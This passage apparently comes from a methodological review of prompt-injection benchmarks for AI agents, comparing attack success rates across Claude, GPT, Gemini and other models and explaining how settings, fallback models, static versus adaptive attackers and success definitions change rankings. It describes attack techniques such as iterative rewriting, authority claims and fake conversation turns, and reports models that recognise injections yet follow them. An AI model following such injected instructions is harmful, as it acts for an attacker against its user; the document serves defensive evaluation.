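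Probes also seem to work less well in computer use than in coding. They cut the ASR of Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by only 28% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. This may be because an instruction is harder to detect in a screenshot than in text. If so, probes alone would give less protection to an agent that reads screenshots than to one that reads page text, and a pop-up test should report which kind of agent it used.

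### Thinking on and off

For Opus 4.8, thinking mode raised the attack success rate in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5% and lowered it in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%. In computer use it made little difference, at 7.14% with thinking and 6.21% without. Anthropic doesn't explain why the browser and coding results moved in opposite directions. The number of scenarios with a successful attack also rose from 60 to 81 in the browser and fell from 38 to 23 in coding, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either change.

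The ranking of two models can depend on their settings. In the browser, Mythos 5 with thinking did slightly better than Opus 4.8 with thinking but much worse than Opus 4.8 without it.

Gray Swan later found that its coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking for Claude 5 models, because a new default switched it on unless the tester set it explicitly. The card's results therefore don't reliably show how much thinking matters for Opus 5 outside the browser, although they appeared to show that it made little difference. The error did not affect Opus 4.8, an earlier-generation model. Anthropic published corrected results in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

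| Model, computer use without probes | Thinking on | "Thinking off", July | Thinking off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% | 4.86% |

In computer use, Opus 5's attack success rate was a twelfth of Sonnet 5's with thinking on and about three quarters of it with thinking actually off, so most of Opus 5's advantage depended on that setting. The first column uses September's results, so Opus 5 has 0.18% here and 0.54% in the July table.

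In coding, thinking has no consistent effect on how well Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resist attacks. Gray Swan also tested them with a stronger version of Shade. The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was 19.47% with thinking and 40.30% without. Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking, at 90.93% compared with 84.94% without.

Comparing models with thinking on and off is becoming harder. Users can't switch thinking off in Claude Cowork or in Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports the same of Opus 5.5. Developers can still adjust Opus 5.5's reasoning effort, so testers can compare effort levels instead.

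### When a different model answers

Safeguards against misuse can change the results of prompt-injection tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter classifiers against misuse in hacking and biology. When Fable's hacking classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Since September, Anthropic has included these fallbacks in its injection tests because it now requires outside evaluators to keep the blocking classifiers on.

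In the standard coding test, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 9.26%, compared with 0.3% for Sonnet 5. But Fable 5.1's figure almost entirely measures Opus 4.8, which wrote 95% of the answers. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of Opus 4.8's answers and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 wrote itself.

The browser test shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic used a new set of 110 environments, with attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

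| Model, thinking on | ASR over attempts, no safeguards against injections | Scenarios with a success, of 110 | ASR over attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% |

Of the 29 attacks that succeeded in the Fable 5.1 tests, 20 were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in only 11% of attempts. About one in six attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on Fable 5.1 itself. The only success against auto mode also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's place just behind Opus 5 may reflect how often each model hands over to another more than how well either resists attacks.

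These splits only approximate the ASR of Fable 5.1 alone. The classifier sends requests that look like hacking to the fallback model, so the attacks that Fable 5.1 answered itself may have been milder. Fallbacks also don't always raise the ASR. On Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, attacks rarely succeeded, and the rate was about the same whichever model answered.

The stronger version of Shade shows how unevenly probes help different models. All four ran with thinking on in the 40 coding scenarios.

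| Model | ASR without probes | ASR with probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |

Without probes, Sonnet 5 was easily the most robust. With probes, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, and Opus 5 went from last place to within three points of Sonnet 5. In the formula above, q₁ is about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 0.8 for Sonnet 5. This is probably because Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks, so the ones that still succeed are subtle enough to get past the probes too. If so, the model and the probes block many of the same attacks, and adding probes to the most robust model may provide little extra protection.

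Handovers to Opus 4.8 may matter less in newer products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer hacking-related requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Fable 5.2's injection results could therefore improve simply because Opus 4.8 answers less often.

### Why attacks on finished products don't rank models

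An outsider who attacks an AI browser tests all of these layers at once and usually can't tell which of them stopped an attack, or even which model answered. Brave's attack on Comet showed that the product had a serious flaw, but it didn't show how often the attack would work or whether another model in the same browser would have refused.

An attack that succeeds on one browser and fails on another doesn't show which model is more resistant. The second browser may have blocked the attacker's site, asked the user for permission, removed the hidden text before the model saw it or run a separate injection check, as Operator did in the *RedTeamCUA* tests. Companies can also fix a product within days of a demonstration without changing the model. To test the model alone, a tester needs the developer's help to switch off these safeguards, as Anthropic switched them off in its own tests.

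### What developers publish

Few companies publish success rates for repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives these rates for three of its four kinds of prompt-injection test, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives only one score, for known attacks. VentureBeat found no injection benchmark in Google's documents for Gemini 3.x. For Meta's Llama models, it lists AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks.

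OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra come from its own automated attacker, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's browser table. Publishing less also makes a company look safer than it should, because readers see alarming figures like the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 only if a developer tests its model without safeguards and publishes the result.

Anthropic's reporting has become less detailed in some respects. In its summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic says that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, while *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) only calls it more resistant. Anthropic also warns in the summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions, which someone reading only the short announcement could easily miss.

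Comparisons between companies remain unequal even when one tester runs every model. Hidden filters at a rival's public access point can make its model look more robust, as in the IPI benchmark. The access point could also make the model look less robust by passing some requests to an older and weaker model, as Fable's handovers did. Default settings can also change without the tester noticing, which led Gray Swan to mislabel its Claude runs even though it was working with Anthropic. A tester is even less likely to discover such a change in a rival's model.

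## How the choice and strength of attacks changes the ranking

Two models tested in the same scaffold, with the same settings and safeguards, can still swap ranks when the tester changes the attacks. Their order can depend on which model the attackers developed their attacks against and how many times they could revise a failed attack.

### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

Static attacks use the same text for every model, and tests with them are cheap and repeatable. However, they become less informative over time because developers can train their models on published attacks. A model that has learned to reject a particular wording may still follow a paraphrase. Once most models reject nearly every attack in a set, their ranking depends on a handful of successful attacks.

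Many static attacks were first developed against one particular model. When testers replay them against another model, they are called transferred attacks, and they favour models unlike the original target. Suppose models A, B and C are equally vulnerable, each falling for ten of 100 possible attacks. Of the ten that work on A, four also work on B and one also works on C. A test built from those ten gives A an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, B 40% and C 10%. If the attacks had been developed against C instead, C would have ranked last. Testers can check for this bias by developing attacks against more than one model, as Yang and colleagues did with their decoy icons.

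An adaptive attack changes in response to the model under test, so it searches for that model's own weak points. The drawback is that no two models face the same text, and a low ASR may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or gave up early. In November 2025, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario in a computer-use test. It never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, but it succeeded at least once in 85.7% of the scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy for Opus 4.5 and planned stronger attacks. In July 2026, 7.14% of attempts in Shade's computer-use test succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. These results alone don't show whether Opus 4.8 was less resistant or Shade had become stronger.

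### Gemini 3.1 Pro in the IPI benchmark

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result in the IPI benchmark shows how transfer can bias a comparison between companies. Anthropic marks this result as not comparable. The people who wrote the attacks had practised on Gemini, so Gemini is in the position of model A in the example. Its ASR is probably too high relative to the others, but the published results don't show by how much.

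The benchmark keeps only attacks that worked well across several models. This makes it less dependent on any single model, because it drops attacks that beat only Gemini. But it also drops attacks that work only on one of the other models, so a model with unusual weaknesses can look more robust than it is. Gray Swan chose the attacks for its earlier Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark in a similar way.

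A low ASR on either benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model resists attacks that work on many models. An advertiser who doesn't know which agent will visit the page has good reason to use such attacks, and the TRAP results suggest that they often transfer between models. A low ASR is weaker evidence that the model resists an attacker who has chosen to target it and studies it.

Anthropic's July coding test may have a similar bias, because Shade had practised on earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, part of the gap between it and Opus 5 comes from that practice.

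### The argument for adaptive tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests with fixed attacks are misleading, because a real attacker acts after the developer has chosen a defence and can design an attack to get around it. Tests should therefore measure how well a defence resists the strongest attack, but a fixed set can't include attacks that somebody designs later. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system. Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers reached the same conclusion after simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defences.

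To test the argument, the researchers attacked 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers. Each attack repeats a loop of proposing candidates, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating the method for the next round. They ran the loop with mathematical optimisation, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with an automated search and with more than 500 human participants.

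Most of the defences had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations, and most had ASRs above 90% under these attacks. Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, ASRs were as low as 1% for Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and for a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The automated search raised both ASRs above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%. Even tests with automated adaptive attacks can understate the risk. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

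These results show that a low static ASR is poor evidence of robustness, but they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn readers not to compare the numbers. An attack that beats almost every defence is also of little use for judging which is better, because two defences with ASRs of 95% and 96% might differ greatly in how much effort an attacker needs to beat them.

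The same argument applies to developers' published scores. The GPT-5.5 score that VentureBeat lists was measured against known attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's browser results, which used adaptive attacks.

### Real injections, replayed and revised

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity and two American universities, compares static and adaptive attacks on the same models. The researchers started with pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and a page needed at least four of the six votes to be kept.

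Language models then rewrote the rest of each page to remove private details, but left the injection unchanged. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with injections from real websites and the rest with injections from an earlier benchmark. Each pair has an attacked page and a clean copy, with the same user task and expected answer. Every page is available as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, so a tester can separate the injection's effect from the effect of a difficult page.

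The vote introduces its own bias. An injection that two of the three voting models overlooked could not enter the benchmark, so the subtlest attacks may be missing. The researchers also later tested GPT-5.5, which was one of the voting models.

In the adaptive test, the researchers gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, a program listed the unmet parts of the attacker's goal, and Claude Opus 4.7 examined what the agent had done. A language model then changed the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The software grouped earlier versions by strategy and sometimes returned to the original injection to avoid relying on one idea. The search stopped at the first successful attack or after 64 attempts.

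The table gives the ASR over tasks. The last two columns split the adaptive results by whether the attacker's goal was to change something in an application, such as a file or message, or to change the agent's answer.

| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, application goals | Within 64 attempts, answer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
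| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The original injections succeeded six times each against Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. After adaptation, Kimi K2 had the highest ASR of the seven models, almost 17 points above Haiku 4.5's. The original injections succeeded in 21 tasks against Sonnet 5 and only five against GPT-5.5, a difference too large to explain by chance. But after adaptation, Sonnet 5's ASR was less than half of GPT-5.5's. The static test's ranking of these two models is therefore wrong for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

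Neither the original injections nor the 64-attempt attacks separate all the models well. The original injections almost never work, so all seven models are within four points of each other. After 64 attempts, the four weakest models are within three points because almost every attack on them succeeds. The application goals separate the models better, and they are closer to the harm a malicious pop-up might do, such as changing an account. On those goals, Sonnet 5's ASR is less than a third of GPT-5.5's.

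In 284 tasks, attacks succeeded against all seven models, even though the software developed the attacks separately for each model. Those tasks account for about 90% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the most robust model, so some tasks may be very easy to attack.

The choice of attacker could have affected the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the revised injections, and the first two were also targets. A model might be especially good at writing text that persuades itself, and the researchers did not repeat the test with other writers. The seven targets also don't include the newest models. Huang and colleagues found zeros for two of those, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those results are more convincing than zeros from a fixed set of attacks would be, because these attacks also adapted, though the attacker and budget were different.

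Adapting the injections also weakened a safeguard. The researchers trained a small detector that blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections, then placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Original injection | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts | Clean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% | 97.85% |
| With the detector | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% | 91.21% |

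The detector cut the ASR by about two-thirds against the original injections, but by only a tenth when the attacker had up to 64 attempts. It still raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting 64 for each task in which every attempt failed.

### Models that spot an injection and still follow it

*BrowseSafe++* also showed sixteen models pages from 9,175 pairs and asked whether each page contained an injection. It scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of attacks a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

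| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 88.96 | 89.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 90.07 | 90.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 89.54 | 87.44 |

GPT-6 Astra led these models in all three text views, but the order of the other three changed each time the page view changed. Screenshots made a much larger difference among smaller models. GPT-5.4 nano scored almost six points higher than Haiku 4.5 on accessibility trees but 27 points lower on screenshots. A ranking of detectors therefore applies only to the page view used in the test, even when the attacks are identical.

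Recognising an injection did not stop models from following it. In a separate run, fifteen of the models carried out the user's task on the attacked pages, with the original injections. They followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74.15% of those the same model had correctly flagged the page when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, 12.66% for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B instead failed to flag the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages.

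These figures seem to contradict Sonnet 5's good result in the adaptive test, partly because the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format, while the adaptive test required the attacker's full goal. The prompt also told agents to complete every step without asking for confirmation. Sonnet 5 may go along with small requests on a page more readily than GPT-5.5 but resist more of the harmful ones, though the researchers did not test this. Claude models do not always come first. Two newer ones also followed real injections much more often than GPT-6 Astra on pages they had flagged.

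### Success within several attempts

Some developers report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the formula that overestimated the risk for GPT-5.6 Sol:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gray Swan tested this on its ART benchmark by measuring attack success after one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 shows the results only as a chart. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the numbers from a chart in Anthropic's announcement, and The Decoder reports the same numbers for Opus 4.5. The predictions below use the first column as p.

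| Model, thinking mode | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

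The formula predicts too much success for every model. For Opus 4.5, the error grows from about five points at ten attempts to 36 at 100. As with Sol, the likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If pᵢ is the chance of success in scenario i, the right calculation averages over all n scenarios:

P(k) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

When p varies across scenarios, this always gives a lower result than putting the average p into the simple formula, because extra attempts add little where the attacker has already succeeded and nothing where no attack works.

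Splitting the scenarios into two groups closely reproduces Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the others, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Other splits would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. For the other four models, the same kind of split still predicts too high a success rate after ten attempts, so their chances of resisting an attack probably vary more between scenarios.

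Opus 5's result in computer use is more extreme. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of its attempts. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the simple formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes were in one scenario.

Adaptive attacks can have the opposite effect, because the attacker learns from each attempt and p rises during the search. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injection succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 4.00% of the time. If p had stayed the same, the success rate after eight attempts would have been 28%, but the measured rate was 78.91%. A single-attempt ASR can therefore overstate or understate the danger from repeated attacks, depending on whether the attacker replays a fixed set or learns.

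The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. For example, one model might have a 3% risk per attempt in every scenario, and another a 50% risk per attempt in a tenth of the scenarios and no risk elsewhere. After one attempt, the first model has the lower ASR, at 3% against 5%. After 100 attempts, its ASR is 95%, while the second model's is 10%. The first model is a better fit for a user who expects a single crude attack, but not for one who expects a persistent attacker and can avoid the risky scenarios.

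### Using the same attacker for every model

Using the same attacker against every model can make adaptive tests fairer. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses the open model Qwen3.6-35B to write the attacks and work out why they failed, whichever model is under test. This is meant to ensure that differences in the results reflect the target and not the attacker's strength.

AutoPI, an adaptive attacker, starts with a standard injection and then writes one for each of 132 ways of phrasing an attack, such as a false error message. It revises each failed injection up to three times, making at most 529 attempts. Another version only rewrites the standard injection, up to 600 times. Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, where agents use text-based tools for banking, travel and office work. The table gives the share of scenarios in which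 at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard injection, unchanged | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, all phrasings | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, rewrites of the standard injection | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Adaptation mostly widened the gap between Qwen and Haiku here, whereas in *BrowseSafe++* it reversed the order of some models. The standard injection succeeded about two and a half times as often against Qwen as against Haiku, and the adaptive attackers succeeded roughly 7 to 16 times as often. Adaptation raised the number of scenarios broken for Haiku only from four to six out of 97. Nasr and colleagues broke several other defences in over 95% of cases, a much higher rate than Haiku's, although the attackers and budgets differed.

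Using the same attacker doesn't remove every bias. Qwen was attacking a copy of itself, which may have helped it find persuasive wording, and PIMiner had built its library of strategies by practising on Qwen. But Climbing the Hill trained against other models and had the largest gap, so practice on Qwen can't be the main explanation. More seriously, the attacker may have been too weak for Haiku. Damianakis and Psounis did not vary the model that wrote AutoPI's attacks, and they did not test the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

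Attacks also differ in how much compute each attempt takes. For each attempt, PIMiner writes about ten thousand tokens and uses about 24 times as much compute as AutoPI. On Qwen, Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave attackers roughly equal amounts of compute where they could, which allowed 32 attempts per scenario for PIMiner, 41 for Climbing the Hill and 529 for AutoPI's full list. A comparison at 100 attempts each would have favoured the attackers that use more compute per attempt.

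An attacker can also have a high ASR while testing very few weaknesses. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes on Qwen included a claim of authority, so a test with that attacker could miss a model's weakness to other methods. If R(c) is the share of scenarios in which a model withstands technique c, its robustness depends on the smallest R(c), because an attacker needs only one technique that works. A test that leaves out the technique the model withstands least often makes the model look more robust than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns. The general attacker had not fully explored this more effective method.

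### What real attackers can do

The main objection to strong adaptive tests is that they give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. AutoPI's attacker even knows what the user asked for and can read what the agent did after each failure. Damianakis and Psounis say that their figures therefore don't estimate the risk from real-world attackers.

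Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources for a different reason. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for judging a claim of security, but it is less useful for choosing between two models that both fail eventually, where the most important difference may be the resources an attack needs.

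The objection is also weaker for products that anyone can buy. An attacker can subscribe to the same browser agent, build a copy of the target page and practise there without alerting the site's owner. The agent's developer might still notice the repeated attacks, and the attacker would have to guess the user's task. The attack would therefore be developed on the right model but transferred from slightly different tasks, and few published tests measure exactly this kind of transfer.

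An attacker who buys advertising doesn't need to succeed against any particular user, because a single injection on a public page could affect every agent that reads it, as Anthropic points out. If 10,000 agents load an advertisement that works 0.5% of the time, the attacker can expect about 50 successes without revising it. The most relevant figure for this kind of attack is the single-attempt ASR on unfamiliar tasks. For a company whose agent might attract a determined attacker, success within many attempts is more relevant. By single-attempt ASR on the original injections in *BrowseSafe++*, Kimi K2 is as safe as Haiku 4.5 and safer than Sonnet 5, but by success within many attempts it is the least safe of the seven models.

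## What counts as a successful attack

Testers who run the same attacks on the same models can still rank the models differently if they define success differently. In the ANGLER tests, for example, counting clicks as successes would have given GPT-4o a banner attack success rate of 89.3% instead of 39.3%.

### A chain of three events

An attack on a web agent succeeds only if the agent meets it (M), starts to follow it (F) and completes the attacker's goal (C). The ASR over runs is therefore a product, similar to the earlier formula for model size but with a separate factor for meeting the attack:

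ASR = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(C | M, F)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(F | M) is the share of runs in which the agent follows the attack, counting only runs in which it meets the attack. This middle factor is closest to what people mean by a model's robustness. The other two depend mostly on how well the agent browses. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
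|---|---|---|
| Meets the attack | 90% | 100% |
| Follows it, having met it | 80% | 20% |
| Completes the goal, having started | 10% | 90% |
| ASR | 7.2% | 18% |

The weak model follows attacks four times as often, but its attack success rate (ASR) is less than half the strong model's because it rarely finishes what it starts. If its next version finished 90% of what it started and was otherwise unchanged, its ASR would rise to 65%.

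*RedTeamCUA* shows the same effect in real agents. Its researchers read about 50 full runs for each model, all using Anthropic's computer-use tools, and sorted them by how they ended.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the attack | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the attack | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Recognised it and avoided the harmful action | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
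| Tried to follow it but failed | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Completed the attacker's goal | 25 | 24 | 38 | 25 |
| ASR over runs | 50% | 48% | 83% | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate (ASR) for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 reached 70% of the attacks, followed 91% of those it reached, and completed 78% of those it followed. It resisted few attacks, but many failed because it got lost before reaching or completing them. Opus 4.6 reached every attack, followed half of them, and completed every one it followed. Opus 4.5 got lost much less often than Sonnet 3.7 but was not much better at resisting attacks.

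The researchers chose these tasks for their high attack success rate (ASR), so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. By contrast, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an ASR of zero in the ANGLER tests because they almost never started.

### WASP and its two success rates

Evtimov and colleagues built WASP to measure separately whether an agent starts the attacker's task and whether it finishes it. The tests run on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store code. Like an ordinary user, the attacker can write posts, comments and GitLab issues, but can't create pop-ups, change the page layout, edit what others wrote or access the agent's internals.

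The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account. The researchers checked that each goal was achievable on the site. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and delivered each attack in two ways, either with all the instructions in plain text or with the attacker's goal hidden in a link's URL. This makes 84 test cases.

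For the intermediate attack success rate (ASR), GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task. For the end-to-end ASR, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved on the site. The table leaves out versions with an added warning in the prompt. The fourth column is based on the assumption that every completed attack also counted as a diversion.

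| Model and scaffold | Intermediate ASR | End-to-end ASR | Completed, as a share of diversions | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool calls | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Anthropic's computer-use scaffold | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's computer-use scaffold | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, tool calls | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% | 29.8% |
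| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena scaffold, tree and numbered elements | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, VisualWebArena scaffold, tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena scaffold, tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% | 82.1% |

The two rates differ by 31 to 69 percentage points, a gap Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". When they labelled a set of GPT-4o's runs by hand, the agent's first action served the attacker in nearly half of them, but the agent often then clicked something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. In one run, it opened the account settings as the attacker wanted, lost track of the instruction and went back to look for the user's GitLab issue. By then it no longer had the issue's address, so it completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

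GPT-4o mini with tool calls is the clearest example of a weak agent that looks safe. Attacks diverted it in more than half of the cases, but it has the lowest end-to-end attack success rate in the table. It also completed fewer than a third of the users' very easy tasks.

The two rates can also rank attacks differently by how dangerous they are. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link attacks caused 34 diversions in 42 cases but never achieved the attacker's goal. The plain-text attacks caused only 11 diversions but achieved the goal three times. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that an agent working from screenshots may not see the whole address, so it follows the link without reading the rest of the instruction.

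WASP's attacker is less realistic in one respect, because the injected text in the main results mentions the user's own request, which a stranger posting on Reddit wouldn't know. With generic wording and a warning in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's intermediate ASR fell from 50.0% to 32.1% and its end-to-end ASR from 3.6% to zero. End-to-end attacks succeeded 14 times against o1 but no more than five times in any other row of the table, which is too few to rank the other models.

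All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later researchers have mostly used WASP to test defences, as in *Prismata*. In November 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reported ASRs of 25.5% for undefended agents that used only a browser and 16.2% for those that could also call the site's functions directly. An agent that wrote its whole plan as a program before seeing any page had an ASR of 0% on both of WASP's measures. The figures for undefended agents are averages over the two sites, so they don't show how any particular newer model performs.

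The difficulty of the attacker's goal can affect the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the choice of model does. In *RedTeamCUA*, attacks placed on a copy of Reddit instructed GPT-4o to steal data from the user's computer or to tamper with files on it. GPT-4o tried to steal data in 88.3% of cases but never succeeded, while it tried to tamper with files in 95.2% of cases and succeeded in 90.5%. A benchmark made up mostly of long, difficult goals will therefore give a low ASR to models that can't complete such tasks, even if they try to follow the attacks.

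### Steps, attempts, scenarios and tasks

An attack success rate (ASR) can change more with whether testers count steps, attempts, scenarios or tasks than with the choice of model. Suppose a tester combines five user tasks with four attacks each, which gives 20 scenarios, and runs every scenario three times. Each of the 60 attempts has ten steps with a pop-up on screen. The agent clicks the pop-up on 30 of these 600 steps, and the clicks fall in 12 attempts, six scenarios and three tasks. The ASR is then 5% by step, 20% by attempt, 30% by scenario and 60% by task.

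| Unit | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Attempt | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Scenario | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Task | 3 of 5 | 60% |

All four rates describe the same behaviour. The 2024 pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in its test of repeated warnings, where agents clicked on 10.4% of steps but in 44% of tasks. If the clicks were independent, about five pop-ups per task would produce that difference. Across their experiments, the task rate was usually several times the step rate when the step rate was below 20%, and the two were generally similar when the step rate was high. A step rate can therefore make a fairly robust model look safer than it would be in use, because one click may be enough to install malware.

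Attack success rates measured per step overcount successes when an agent gets stuck on one pop-up. Rates per task make slow agents look worse, because they meet more pop-ups before they finish. Rates per attempt can depend heavily on a few scenarios in which the attack succeeds every time, and rates per scenario rise as the tester adds attempts.

The reported attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how a paper combines repeated runs. *RedTeamCUA* ran each case three times and published the share of cases in which the attack succeeded at least once, at least twice and all three times. The average of these three shares is the ASR per run, because each case is counted once for every successful run.

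| Agent | At least one run | At least two runs | All three runs | ASR per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, common scaffold | 66.2% | 54.3% | 42.3% | 54.3% |
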